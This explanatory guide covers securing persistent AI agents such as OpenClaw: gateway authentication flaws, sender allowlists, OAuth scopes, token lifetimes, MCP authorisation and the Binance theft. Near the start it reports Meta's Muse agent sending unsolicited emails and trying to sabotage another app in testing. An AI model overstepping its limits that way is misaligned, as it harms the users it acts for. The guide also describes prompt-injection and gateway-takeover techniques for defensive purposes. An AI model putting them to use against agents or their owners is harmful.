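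An agent that runs on a company's servers is still vulnerable to prompt injection. OpenAI has defences against instructions hidden in web pages, but it acknowledges that some of these attacks may still succeed. Meta's Muse, a competing personal agent, sent unsolicited emails in at least one test and tried to sabotage another app the same user was building, according to The News International's *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026). The article gives no details of the testing, so it does not show how often Muse behaves this way. Before connecting accounts to Muse, a user should find out from Meta where it keeps tokens and sessions, how to revoke them, what record of the agent's actions is available and how Meta would report a breach.

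Central storage makes a provider attractive to thieves, because one intrusion could expose many people. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* warns that agent providers will store personal data beyond users' reach. Known breaches have been narrower than the worst case in the table. A 2025 breach tied to Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used, exposed customers' names, email addresses and device details, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* (2026).

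Anyone who takes over an account with an agent may also be able to use its connected services, and they may not need to breach the provider to do so. Axios reports that researchers found allegedly stolen logins for 20 million ChatGPT accounts in circulation. In another case, hackers used a compromised account at an outside AI service to enter the internal systems of Vercel, a web-hosting company. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* describes an optional, stronger sign-in for people at higher risk, but OpenAI's support staff cannot restore access for enrolled users who lock themselves out.

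Self-hosting gives the owner control of the hardware and the stored data, which TechSpot considers OpenClaw's main remaining advantage over commercial agents. If the model runs on a provider's servers, though, much of that data is still sent there as context. Running a model locally would avoid this, but the models that fit on home computers are usually small, and OpenClaw's developers warn that smaller models are easier to manipulate. An owner who chooses a local model for privacy may therefore be more vulnerable to prompt injection.

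Companies can combine the two approaches. For its own persistent agents, OpenAI uses trusted control services, sandboxes, automatic review, separate agent identities and monitoring. A company that self-hosts would have to build or buy much of this. It could instead use a managed product such as OpenAI's workspace agents, which are separate from Dots. Workspace agents ask a person to approve changes by default, but the agent's author can alter that, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*.

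Someone without the time to maintain a dedicated machine is probably safer using a company-run agent with a few connected accounts than running OpenClaw on an everyday laptop. Self-hosting makes more sense for an operator who can maintain a dedicated machine and needs to inspect the agent closely or keep its stored data in-house.

### When not to deploy

Microsoft concluded that most environments may be better off without OpenClaw. IMDA advises against using the open-source version in critical systems or systems that handle sensitive data. IMDA also advises individuals not to use it for financial transactions or sensitive personal information.

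These warnings and the inventory suggest four conditions, any one of which is a good reason not to deploy an agent:

- Nobody can complete the inventory, for example because no one knows what the agent's user account can open.
- An irreversible action would cause unacceptable harm, and only an instruction to the model forbids it.
- The users do not trust one another, and the operator cannot provide separate gateways and credentials.
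- Nobody has the time or authority to install updates, review the agent's activity and revoke its access.

IMDA also advises against leaving an agent unsupervised for long periods when it can run commands or use accounts. Following that advice strictly would rule out many always-on agents. If monitoring is not possible, IMDA suggests limiting how long the agent runs.

In March 2026 China moved to restrict state agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks from using OpenClaw, including on office computers. The authorities' concerns included leaks, unauthorised deletion of data and excessive energy use. China did not ban the software for everyone. On 23 March the State Council Information Office announced security guidance for users, cloud providers and developers, and several local governments planned support for businesses that build on OpenClaw.

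A person who decides against a persistent agent can still use an agent for single tasks. Joe Sullivan, Facebook's former chief security officer, told The News International about booking a rental car through an agent without giving it access to his rental company account. He advises people trying out several agents not to give any of them permanent access to email or other services.

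## Controlling who can reach and instruct the agent

A persistent agent receives instructions through either a messaging channel or the control interface, which connects the operator's browser, phone or command line directly to the gateway. The control interface needs attention first because anyone who gets into it can change the other rules, including who may send messages.

According to OpenClaw, the gateway required a login by mid-2026, and the setup program generated a token for it. Earlier versions were less strict. Three failures from January and February 2026 explain most of the controls a gateway needs.

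### Outside traffic that looked local

A computer can send network traffic to itself through its loopback address, and this traffic never leaves the machine. OpenClaw treated connections from that address as coming from the owner. It automatically approved new devices that connected from there and, in some configurations, did not require a login.

Some operators use a reverse proxy, a program that receives traffic from the internet and passes it on to the gateway, often after adding encryption. When the proxy runs on the same machine as the gateway, it connects over the loopback address, so a visitor from anywhere could look like the owner. A proxy usually adds a line of information, called a header, with the visitor's real address. But the gateway used that header only if the operator had listed the proxy as trusted, and the list was empty by default.

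Shortly after version 2026.1.24-2, orlyjamie and Steinberger fixed the problem in *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy*. The gateway no longer treats a visitor as local if the request carries a proxy's header and the proxy is not on the list. If the operator has also set no login, the gateway refuses the connection. The security company Bitdefender described the problem as a classic deployment mistake and noted that many installations were properly secured.

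Besides being listed, the proxy must overwrite any header it receives instead of adding to it, because a visitor can send a forged one. OpenClaw originally read the first address in the header, which a visitor could have written if the proxy only added entries. Version 2026.2.21 corrected this, according to OSV's *GHSA-2rgf-hm63-5qph*. In March, GitLab's *GHSA-844j-xrrq-wgh4* (2026) described another way to pass off a forged loopback address as the visitor's own. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-rggc-m335-3wvj* (2026) described how a program on the gateway's machine could forge the headers that a trusted proxy uses to identify users.

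These repeated repairs are a good argument against giving local connections special treatment. A gateway that requires the same proof from every caller does not have to work out whether a caller is local.

### CVE-2026-25253: a token sent to the wrong address

OpenClaw's control page runs in a browser and connects to a gateway. Before version 2026.1.29, the page took the gateway's address from the link that opened it. According to OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), the page connected immediately without checking the address and sent the owner's stored token with the connection request. An attacker could therefore receive the token by getting the owner to click a prepared link or visit a hostile site.

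The flaw gave the attacker operator rights over the gateway and, through it, the ability to run commands on the machine, known as remote code execution (RCE). *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), by depthfirst, the security company that reported the flaw, explains why the sandbox did not help. The stolen token included the right to change the gateway's settings and approval rules, so an intruder could turn the sandbox off instead of having to break out of it.

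Since the fix, the page asks the user to confirm a new gateway address before connecting. This prevents the silent leak but relies on the user to recognise a wrong address. A stricter rule would send a credential only to addresses the operator configured in advance.

Suwansathit and colleagues found the same weakness elsewhere in OpenClaw. A tool call could supply the gateway's address, so the model's output could determine where the token was sent. The developers fixed that too, but in July GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) reported another case, limited to addresses on the same machine.

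### ClawJacked: guessing the password through a browser

ClawJacked did not require a stolen token. Luz (2026), in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent*, showed that a website open in the owner's browser could connect to the gateway on the owner's computer and guess its password. Luz leads research at Oasis Security, which sells access controls for AI agents. The attack depended on three weaknesses:

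- **Origin:** when a web page opens this kind of connection, the browser reports which site the page came from, known as its origin. The gateway checked the origin only for callers that identified themselves as its control page or web chat, and it took the caller's word for this.
- **Guessing:** the gateway allowed ten failed passwords a minute and then locked the caller out for five minutes, but it exempted callers on the same machine.
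- **Device approval:** a new device normally needs the owner's approval. The gateway approved local ones silently, and a web page in a local browser counted as local.

In the laboratory, Luz's test page made over 300 guesses per second. At that speed, it could try 10,000 likely passwords in about half a minute. With the normal limit of ten guesses a minute, trying them all would take almost 17 hours, and the owner would have to keep the page open the whole time.

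After a correct guess, an intruder could read past conversations, send instructions to the agent, add scheduled jobs and change the approval rules on connected devices. SecurityWeek's *OpenClaw Vulnerability Allowed Websites to Hijack AI Agents* reported that the attack needed no user interaction, but the owner had to open the hostile page.

*GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), the maintainers' advisory in OSV, describes the flaw as serious but limited to gateways that used a guessable password instead of a token. Guessing at this rate would break the kind of password most people choose. Luz argues that it would break any password a person chooses, but that is too strong for a long and unusual one. Random secrets are much harder to guess. Trying every combination of just ten lower-case letters at 300 a second would take about 15,000 years.

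The advisory lists 2026.2.24 as the last affected version and 2026.2.25 as the first fixed one. *ClawJacked flaw exposed OpenClaw users to data theft* (Paganini, 2026) gives 2026.2.26 as the first fixed version, but Luz and SecurityWeek agree with the advisory. The fix extended the origin check to other browser connections, counted failed password attempts over those connections even when they came from the local machine, and ended silent approval for browser callers other than the control page.

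ClawJacked has its own identifier, recorded in GitLab's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026). It is easy to confuse with CVE-2026-25253 because both vulnerabilities appeared within the same few weeks and let a website take over a local gateway.

| | CVE-2026-25253 | ClawJacked (CVE-2026-32025) |
|---|---|---|
| How the attacker got in | With the owner's stolen token | By guessing the owner's password |
| Who was at risk | Owners who had logged in to the control page | Owners whose gateway used a guessable password |
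| Cause | The control page sent its token to an unchecked address | The gateway skipped several checks for local callers |
| Fix | The user confirms a new address | The checks also cover browser connections |
| First fixed version | 2026.1.29 | 2026.2.25 |

An owner who updated promptly to 2026.1.29 and used a weak password was still open to ClawJacked for almost another month.

### Why listening only on the local machine was not enough

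A gateway that listens only on the loopback address refuses connections from other computers. But the owner's browser is on the same computer, and it runs code from the sites the owner visits.

In CVE-2026-25253, the owner's browser connected outward to the attacker's server and delivered the token, which a limit on the gateway's incoming connections would not prevent. The attacker's own computer could not reach a local gateway, but depthfirst found that the gateway accepted connections from any site, so a hostile page in the owner's browser could reach it. In ClawJacked, the hostile page connected to the local gateway from the start.

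Browsers normally prevent one site from reading another site's responses. This restriction doesn't cover WebSockets, which are connections that stay open so both sides can send messages at any time. The browser sends the page's origin, but the receiving program has to decide whether to refuse the connection. Luz reports that in early 2026, Chrome, Edge and most Firefox installations let a web page open a WebSocket to the user's own machine without asking permission. Safari blocked this for pages loaded over an encrypted connection. Chrome had begun to ask permission for other kinds of local access, but not yet for WebSockets.

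Ordinary OpenClaw installations accept only local connections by default, and the code from January 2026 already did this when the operator had not chosen a setting. Some accounts of the exposed installations nevertheless blamed the default settings.

Inside a container run by the program Docker, the loopback address refers to the container itself, so the owner's browser couldn't reach a gateway that listened only there. The setup script for container installations therefore selects a wider setting called "lan", as OpenClaw's *Docker networking, providers, and storage* explains.

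On a home network, the wider setting usually does not expose the gateway to the internet, because the router blocks incoming connections. The script also generates a token. On a rented server with a public address, strangers may be able to connect. The server's firewall may not stop them, because Docker forwards traffic to containers by a separate route that ordinary firewall rules can miss. OpenClaw's developers tell operators to add rules for that route and then scan the server's public address for open ports.

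### Controls for the gateway

Each control below would have stopped or limited at least one of the three failures, but none is enough without the others.

| Control | What it prevents | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Listen only on the local machine | Direct connections from other computers | A local browser or a proxy |
| Long random token | Guessing | Theft of the token |
| Origin check | Connections from unapproved websites | Programs other than browsers, which can state any origin |
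| Limit on failed logins, including local ones | Fast guessing | A stolen token |
| Explicit approval of each new device | Silent registration of an intruder's device | An owner who approves without checking |
| Trusted-proxy list and overwritten headers | Outside visitors who appear local | Forged headers from a program on the same machine |

A gateway that accepts connections from other computers also needs a list of sites allowed to open its control page. OpenClaw requires this list by default. An operator can enter a wildcard that allows every site, which makes the origin check useless.

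For remote access, OpenClaw's developers prefer Tailscale, a service that links a person's devices in a private network. The gateway can listen only on its own machine while Tailscale controls which devices may connect. OpenClaw can also accept Tailscale's identification of the user instead of a token, but the developers advise against this if untrusted programs might run on the gateway's machine.

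By default, OpenClaw still exempts non-browser local callers from its limit on failed logins, and it approves their devices automatically. This makes little difference on a personal laptop, since a hostile program running as the owner could read the token from the configuration file anyway. It matters more on a computer with several user accounts. File permissions can stop another account from reading the token, but a program in that account can still connect to the loopback address and try to guess a weak password. Someone building a new agent could avoid this problem by limiting failed logins from every caller.

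### The trouble with one shared token

OpenClaw divides operator rights into eight scopes, such as one for reading, one for approvals, and an administrative scope that includes all the others. The shared gateway token largely defeats this division, because anyone who uses it through the gateway's web interface always gets full operator rights.

Suppose an operator writes a program that displays whether the agent is running. The program only needs to read the agent's status, but if it uses the shared token, anyone who copies the token from it can reconfigure the gateway. The operator can't tell from the token whether a request came from the status display or the owner's laptop. To cut off the thief, the operator has to replace the token, restart the gateway and update every other device that used the old token.

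Every extra copy of the token is also another chance for it to leak. GitLab's *GHSA-rchv-x836-w7xp* (2026) describes how OpenClaw's Mac app put the shared token and password into the web address of the control page. The page then saved the token in browser storage that scripts could read.

Giving each device its own token limits the damage if one is stolen. OpenClaw supports this, and an operator can revoke one device's token without replacing the others. A status screen, for example, could have a read-only token, which a thief could not use to change the gateway's settings. According to OpenClaw's *Identity and roles*, a device that reconnects and asks for broader rights needs new approval.

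An operator can also let a proxy check each person's identity and have the gateway assign scopes based on it. This suits a company that already has a sign-in system, but the gateway then depends on the proxy and still has to check that connections don't come from hostile websites. OpenClaw had a flaw in its origin check for this arrangement until version 2026.3.11, according to OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* (2026).

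OpenClaw's developers recommend the shared token for most installations, and it is reasonable for one owner with one computer. It is weak when a second person or a less trusted program needs access. Approving a device also requires care, because a paired Mac can let the gateway run commands on it.

### Deciding who may send messages

OpenClaw's developers tell operators who find several problems to start with any open chat whose agent has tools, before a gateway that is open to the internet. A stranger can misuse an open chat without technical skill, just by asking the agent for something.

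By default, a stranger who sends the agent a private message receives a pairing code, and the agent ignores the message. The operator approves or ignores the pairing request at the gateway. Each code expires after an hour, and each channel holds at most three pending requests, so strangers cannot fill the operator's screen with requests.

The code identifies an account but does not prove who owns it. Someone could create an account with a colleague's name and photograph, request a code and wait for the operator to approve it. The operator can guard against this by asking the colleague to read out the code over the phone or in person.

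An allowlist is stricter because it names the permitted senders in advance, and nobody else receives a code. Operators can also turn off private messages or open them to everyone, though OpenClaw's developers describe opening them to everyone as a last resort.

In group chats, one list controls which groups the agent takes part in, and another can restrict who may instruct it there. Operators can also require a mention, so that the agent responds only when someone addresses it by name. Replying to one of the agent's messages counts as a mention, but OpenClaw checks the lists before it checks for mentions, so a reply does not bypass the list of permitted people.

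Requiring messages to mention the agent by name prevents accidental runs, such as an agent acting on a remark one colleague made to another. It does not stop a hostile member, who can type the name too.

In OpenClaw, an empty allowlist leaves a channel's slash commands (typed instructions that control the agent directly) effectively open to everyone, although an operator might expect it to admit nobody. OpenClaw also saves pairing approvals in a separate file and adds them to the allowlist in the main configuration, so deleting someone from the main list does not cancel an approval they received by pairing.

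On WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram, the developers suggest giving the agent its own phone number. This keeps the owner's personal conversations away from it.

### Permanent identifiers and changeable names

An allowlist works only if the gateway can identify who sent a message. The gateway must first verify that the message came from the messaging service. Many services deliver messages to a webhook, a web address where a program accepts data, and sign each delivery so that the gateway can confirm where it came from. If the gateway doesn't check the signature, anyone who can reach the address can forge both a message and its sender.

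Suwansathit and colleagues found ten early advisories about such failures. Some adapters skipped the check for traffic that appeared local or came through a proxy. The adapter for Twilio, a telephone and text-message service, offered this as an option that its instructions called "less secure". GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) describes a similar mistake in the adapter for BlueBubbles, which relays iMessages. The adapter accepted any request from the loopback address without the configured password, so a reverse proxy on the same machine could open it to outsiders. The January fix for the gateway's own connections had not covered this adapter.

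The next step is to identify the sender by something the sender cannot change. Nextcloud Talk, a chat program that organisations can host themselves, gives each user a permanent identifier and a display name. OpenClaw used to accept either one. If the operator had approved "alice", any other user could change their display name to "alice" and give the agent orders. The developers fixed this by removing the check against display names.

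Approving contacts by Telegram username is unsafe, though less obviously so, because only one account can hold a given username at a time. If an approved contact gave up a username and a stranger claimed it, the stranger would inherit the contact's access. OpenClaw now requires the permanent number that Telegram assigns to every account. Before the fix, one of OpenClaw's automated tests confirmed that approval by username worked. The developers kept the test but changed it to check that such approval fails.

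A repair command is meant to keep approved people from being locked out. It looks up the Telegram account behind each username and saves the account's number. Because the lookup finds only the current holder, an operator should confirm that each username still belongs to the approved person before running the command. Otherwise, a stranger who has taken over a username could gain permanent approval.

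OpenClaw still lets operators match people by name on Slack, Discord, Microsoft Teams and several other services, through a setting whose name begins with "dangerously". A permanent identifier is safer but identifies only an account. If someone steals a colleague's phone or password, the agent will accept the thief's messages as the colleague's.

### Separate conversations and visible text

By default, OpenClaw puts all private messages into one session so that an owner can continue the same conversation when moving from phone to laptop. If two people use the agent, the model's context then includes one person's private questions when it answers the other. The guided setup avoids this by creating a separate session for each sender on each channel, unless the operator has already chosen another arrangement. An installation configured by hand may still use a single session.

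An operator can also link several accounts that belong to one person, so the conversation continues across them. A mistaken link would merge two people's conversations.

Separate sessions do not settle whose words reach the model in a group chat, and neither does the list of people who may start a run. OpenClaw offers three choices for the text that surrounds an approved person's message:

- **Everything**, the default, includes quoted messages and thread history from anyone.
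- **Approved senders only** leaves out text from people who are not on the allowlist.
- **Approved senders plus one quotation** also includes a single message that someone has explicitly quoted.

The stricter settings make some answers worse, because a thread summary will omit anything said by people not on the list. They also apply only to chat text, so an email or file that an approved person asks the agent to read can still contain hostile instructions.

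### One agent in a company chat

Suppose a software company adds an agent to a Slack channel used by eight support staff and one guest, who works for a customer. The agent can search the support mailbox, which contains messages from all the company's customers.

The operator lists the eight employees by their permanent Slack identifiers and requires a message to mention the agent before it responds. The agent does not respond to the guest. Later, the guest posts a message in a thread saying that any summary should include recent complaints from other customers. An employee then asks the agent to summarise the thread. With the default setting, the model receives the guest's message as part of a run the employee was allowed to start, and it may search the mailbox for those complaints.

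If the operator limits the context to messages from approved senders, the agent won't see the guest's sentence or the guest's description of the problem, which the employee probably wanted in the summary. The employee might paste that description into a new message, and the gateway would then treat it as the employee's own text.

The filter also doesn't control who reads the answer. If an employee asks which other customers have reported the same fault, the agent posts the reply in the channel, where the guest can see it. OpenClaw can also display tool requests and results in a chat, and its developers advise keeping this turned off in public channels. Even with it off, the final answer may contain private information.

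Moving the employees' questions into private messages would hide the answers from the guest. Separate sessions would also keep one employee's conversation out of another's context. But all eight employees could still ask for anything in the mailbox, including messages the company meant only some of them to see. OpenClaw does not check whether each employee may read a particular email, although it stops anyone but the owner from using the agent to schedule jobs or change the gateway's configuration, whatever the other settings.

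The company could instead run two agents on separate gateways. The agent in the shared channel would have access only to public help pages and the guest's own support case, so manipulating it could not expose another customer's complaints. The second agent could search the mailbox from a channel without guests, if everyone there already had permission to read the whole mailbox. When an employee left, the operator would have to remove them from both agents' allowlists and from any saved pairing approvals.

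## Giving the agent its own identity and limited authority

An allowlist controls who can give the agent orders, but the services it uses check only the credential sent with each request. The operator therefore has to decide which identity the agent presents to each service and how much authority that identity has.

### Three ways for an agent to sign in

An agent can log in as its user, with the user's password or a browser where the user is already signed in. It can act for the user through a delegated token, which a service issues to the agent's software once the user agrees. Or it can have its own account, as a new colleague would.

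| | Logs in as the user | Uses a delegated token | Has its own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can reach | Everything the user can, often including account settings | The part of the user's data that the token's scopes cover | What the operator or others have shared with that account |
| How its actions appear in the service's log | As the user's own | As the user's, with the name of the connected app if the service records it | As the agent's |
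| How to withdraw access | Change the password and end every open session | Remove that app's access | Disable the account |

An agent that logs in as the user can use almost any website, including those without an API. But if the agent deletes a file, the service's log attributes the deletion to the user, and only the agent's own transcript can show otherwise. Cutting off the agent's access usually means signing the user out everywhere too.

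A delegated token avoids most of this. It also suits an agent with several users, as long as the agent holds a separate token for each user and uses the token of whoever made the request. In the earlier example of the payroll manager and the contractor, the file service would then deny the contractor the salary file. Ordinary code has to choose the token, because someone could manipulate the model into choosing the manager's.

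Giving the agent its own account makes sense when the work belongs to a team, such as sorting a support inbox. The service's log then identifies the agent but not the person who made the request, so the gateway has to record who that was. Everyone who can instruct the agent can also use its access, which is the confused deputy problem again. The account can also remain open after the employee who set it up leaves, so somebody has to be responsible for closing it.

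Microsoft's security researchers recommend giving OpenClaw its own accounts and short-lived tokens. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) describes giving an agent its own user account on the computer as well. The agent runs in a separate Windows session under that account, and Windows attributes everything in the session to the agent. Microsoft announced this in June as an early preview. But if the agent opens the employee's mailbox with the employee's token, the mail service may still record that the employee opened it.

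Official guidance is at an early stage. In February, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST proposes a project to adapt existing identity systems to agents and asks companies and agencies how to identify and control agents, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Ahead of a November talk on NIST's next steps, Galluzzo (2026) noted in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the draft had received over 600 formal responses. The draft is a concept paper and sets no requirements, so builders cannot yet follow it as a standard.

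### An OAuth grant, step by step

Many delegated tokens come from OAuth, a standard that lets a program use part of a person's account without the password. For example, an employee might use OAuth to connect an agent to an online calendar.

1. **Request.** The agent's software opens the calendar service's authorisation page in the employee's browser. The link identifies the software and lists the scopes it wants, such as reading events.

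2. **Consent.** The employee signs in on the service's own page, which displays the scopes, and approves or refuses them.

3. **Exchange.** The service sends a one-time code back through the browser. The software exchanges the code for tokens at the authorisation server, the part of the service that issues them. In current versions of OAuth, the software must also prove that it started the request, so an intercepted code is useless on its own.

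4. **Access token.** The software attaches this token to every calendar request. The calendar checks that the token has not expired and that its scopes cover the request.

5. **Refresh token.** When the access token expires, the software presents a second, longer-lived token and receives a new access token. The employee does not have to be there, which is how an agent can keep working overnight.

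6. **Revocation.** The employee removes the agent from the account's list of connected apps, or the software asks the server to cancel its tokens. The refresh token stops working. Some services also check each access token against a central record and can refuse it immediately. Others check only its signature and expiry date, so a copied access token works until it expires.

The consent page lists types of access rather than tasks, so an employee who wants the agent to move one dentist appointment has to let it change every event in the calendar, probably for months.

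### How agents end up with too much authority

Some services offer only broad scopes. Gmail's read-only scope covers the whole mailbox, so an agent that needs airline confirmations can also read password-reset links. GitHub's older "repo" scope lets a program read and change the private repositories its user can change, even if the program only needs to read one.

An operator who cannot limit a token's permissions can often restrict what the account behind it can reach. For example, a mail rule could forward airline confirmations to the agent's own mailbox, so the agent would not need access to the main one. Sharing a single calendar or folder with the agent's account works the same way.

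Software also tends to request, at installation, every scope that any of its features might use. A revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025), which connects agents to outside tools, lets software request scopes as it needs them. A tool server can reply that a request needs a further scope, and the software then asks the user for it. This works better when the user is present than for an always-on agent, which may need a scope overnight and have to wait for approval. The operator can approve the scopes for scheduled jobs in advance and grant rarer, more dangerous ones only when requested.

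Access granted through OAuth often outlasts the task it was granted for, because OAuth cannot detect when the task is finished. If the sibling in the iPad errand had connected the mailbox only to find that receipt, the agent could still search the mailbox the following year. Deleting the agent removes the tokens stored on the computer, but the service may still accept copies that a thief made earlier. The owner should therefore revoke the access before deleting the agent.

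Microsoft advises companies to watch for "consent drift", in which an app's permissions change after it has been approved. It suggests listing the connected apps with powerful permissions, checking who publishes each one and investigating sudden changes. A home user can do a simpler version by opening each account's list of connected apps and removing any that aren't needed for a current task.

### What a shorter token life gains

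If a thief copies a token at a random moment in its life, on average half of that life remains. The thief can use a 90-day token for an average of 45 days and a one-hour token for an average of 30 minutes, which is 2,160 times shorter.

| What the thief copies | What the owner does | Average time the access lasts |
|---|---|---|
| A 90-day access token | Does not notice | 45 days |
| A 90-day access token | Revokes it three days after the theft | Just under 3 days |
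| A one-hour access token | Does not notice | 30 minutes |
| A one-hour access token and a 90-day refresh token | Does not notice | 45 days |

The second row assumes revocation takes effect immediately. The average is slightly below three days because a few of the stolen tokens would have expired sooner anyway.

The last row describes a common arrangement, in which the agent stores its access token and refresh token in the same place. A thief who can read the access token can also read the refresh token and use it to request a new access token every hour. The thief then keeps access until the refresh token expires, so the access token's short life adds almost no protection. Some services extend a refresh token's life each time a program uses it, and on those services the thief's access may have no fixed end.

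Keeping the refresh token in a separate process that the agent can't access restores the benefit. A service can also tie the token to a cryptographic key, so that a stolen copy is useless unless the thief copies the key as well.

Another remedy is rotation, in which the server replaces the refresh token each time the software uses it. If a thief uses a stolen copy first, the agent will later present the old token. This reuse shows that two parties have held the token, but not which one is the thief, so the server cancels the whole grant. If the agent refreshes every hour, the thief would have access for about two hours at most. But a paused agent doesn't present its old token, so nothing alerts the server. An operator who stops using an agent for a few weeks should revoke its access.

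Short token lifetimes do little against a thief who still controls the agent's computer and can copy each new token as it arrives. They also do not limit what the thief can do before a token expires, and 30 minutes may be long enough to copy a mailbox, so tokens still need narrow scopes.

### Passing authority to another agent or a tool server

Suppose the employee's main agent can read mail, read the calendar and change the calendar. It asks a second agent to find a free afternoon. If the main agent hands over its own token, the second agent gets all three permissions, and the services cannot tell the two agents apart.

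The second agent should get only the permissions that the first agent holds and the task requires, in this case permission to read the calendar. If the second agent asks to send mail, the request should fail because the first agent doesn't have that permission to pass on. The new token should also expire no later than the original.

One way to do this is OAuth Token Exchange, a standard the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020 as RFC 8693. The first agent's software sends its token to the authorisation server and names the service and narrower scopes the second agent needs. The server checks the request and issues a new token.

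The standard allows both delegation, where the new token names the employee and the agent acting for the employee, and impersonation, where it names only the employee. Delegation is the better choice for agents because a log can then record both, and an investigator will want to know which agent acted. When several agents pass a task along, the token can also list the earlier agents, but under the standard, services are supposed to ignore them when deciding whether to allow a request.

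RFC 8693 does not require the new token to be narrower than the old one. Whether it is narrower depends on the authorisation server's rules, which the operator has to configure or check.

A narrow token also does not control what the second agent sends back. Its answer enters the first agent's context, and a hostile instruction in that answer could lead the first agent to misuse its wider permissions. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026) warn in *Security of OpenClaw Agents* that a vulnerability in one agent may spread to other agents and services.

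Calling a tool server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) raises the same problem. If the agent asks an MCP server to look up an event, that server may have to contact the calendar service. The agent should use one token to access the MCP server, and the server should use a separate token to access the calendar.

*The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* reports that MCP has required tokens to be audience-bound since mid-2025. Each token names the server it is for, and any other server must reject it. The 2025 specification also prohibited MCP servers from forwarding the agent's token to another service. Without these rules, a malicious calendar server could use the agent's token to access the agent's mail server.

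Many servers may never apply the authorisation rules. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) makes authorisation optional, and Censys found thousands of MCP servers that required no credentials. The OAuth procedure also covers only connections over the web. A server that runs as a local program instead takes its credentials from its startup settings, which may include a broad, permanent key that the user never saw on a consent page.

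The current Model Context Protocol specification dates from 28 July 2026, and the protocol's blog lists "authorization hardening" among its changes. As part of this, according to *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook*, an authorisation server's reply now identifies the server that issued it. An agent may deal with many such servers, and checking the issuer helps its software avoid sending one server's authorisation code to another. That mistake would resemble CVE-2026-25253, in which OpenClaw's control page sent a token to an address it hadn't checked.

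The new version also discourages letting software register itself automatically with an authorisation server. It recommends instead that the software's publisher keep a document describing the software at a fixed web address. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that one MCP deployment can involve several programs and organisations, each of which must determine which of the others to trust.

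A June 2026 addition lets a company's central sign-in system handle consent. An employee who logs in gets access to every MCP server the company has approved, as rohitraj.tech's *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* describes. Administrators can then withdraw access in one place, and employees no longer have to judge a series of consent pages. But an agent that receives the employee's full set of servers has access to many that the day's tasks do not need. A company can reduce this unneeded access by approving a shorter list of servers for agents than for people.

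### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after using one of its internal AI tools to reach employees' computers. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

Binance published its findings on 3 November. The fullest summary is by Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*:

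- **June:** an engineer who helped run the wallet systems downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets.
- **September:** a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, downloaded a fake interview assignment onto a work computer. It contained malware.
- **20 October:** from the second engineer's computer, the attackers used the internal AI tool to compromise the computers of the first engineer and a third. On the first engineer's new computer they found a token that allowed its holder to deploy containers.
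- **29 October:** working from the third engineer's computer, they used the first engineer's stolen credentials to deploy a container and run a malicious script. Within minutes, Binance's wallets began sending out cryptocurrency.

The published accounts do not show what access the AI tool had, whether it acted under its own account or the second engineer's, whether the attackers manipulated its model, or whether it ran continuously. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. The rebuild may mean the old controls were too loose, but a company might rebuild any system that intruders had used.

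Press accounts differ on how important the tool was. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) begins by saying that the hackers used the tool to take control of the wallets. In the article's later timeline, the tool has a smaller role. It helped the attackers reach two engineers' computers, and nine days later they used stolen credentials to attack the wallet-signing service.

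Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, called the tool the only new element. Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the other steps, including an "over-broad deployment permission", were conventional and that none "required a model".

Segal's reading fits the published sequence of events better than Constantin's opening does. The deployment token mattered more directly to the theft because it let the attackers place their own program where it could request withdrawals. Binance's first statement, *Security Incident Update*, reported no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. The attackers apparently did not need the keys, because Binance's own signing service approved the transfers for them. The signing service was a confused deputy, and that stage of the attack did not require a language model.

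The tool may still have been essential to getting that far. If it had broad access of its own to employees' computers, anyone who took over one engineer's computer could use that access. Making the tool act with each user's own permissions might then have stopped the attackers at that computer. If the attackers used the tool only to prepare something that they sent to colleagues by ordinary means, narrower permissions for it would have changed little. The public evidence does not show which happened.

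It is also unclear whether a shorter-lived deployment token would have helped. The attackers reached the first engineer's computer on 20 October and used the stolen credentials on 29 October. A one-hour token copied on the first day would have expired by then, but attackers who still controlled the computer could have copied a newer one. A token that could not deploy anything near the wallets would have been better protection.

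Revocation was also slow. Suspending withdrawals did not stop all the transfers, and Binance had to build new procedures for revoking authorisations during the theft, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). The last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. These were wallet authorisations rather than OAuth grants, but an agent's operator can face the same problem. Before connecting an important account, the operator can revoke a test token and measure how long the service still accepts it.

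## Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

A narrowly scoped credential still works for anyone who copies it, and accidental copies are easy to make because the runtime saves much of what an agent reads and prints. To protect a credential, an operator has to know every place it could end up.

### Where secrets come to rest

OpenClaw's developers tell operators to assume that anything in its state folder may contain secrets. Their guidance from July 2026 covers these places, most of them inside that folder:

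| Place | What it may contain |
|---|---|
| Main configuration file | Gateway token, model provider settings |
| Credentials folder | WhatsApp login, lists of approved senders |
| Each agent's login profiles | API keys, OAuth tokens |
| Environment variables and .env files | Provider keys, bot tokens |
| Browser profile | Signed-in sessions |
| Transcripts | Pasted secrets, file contents, command output |
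| Gateway logs | Summaries of tool calls, errors, web addresses |
| Sandbox workspaces | Copies of files that tools read or wrote |

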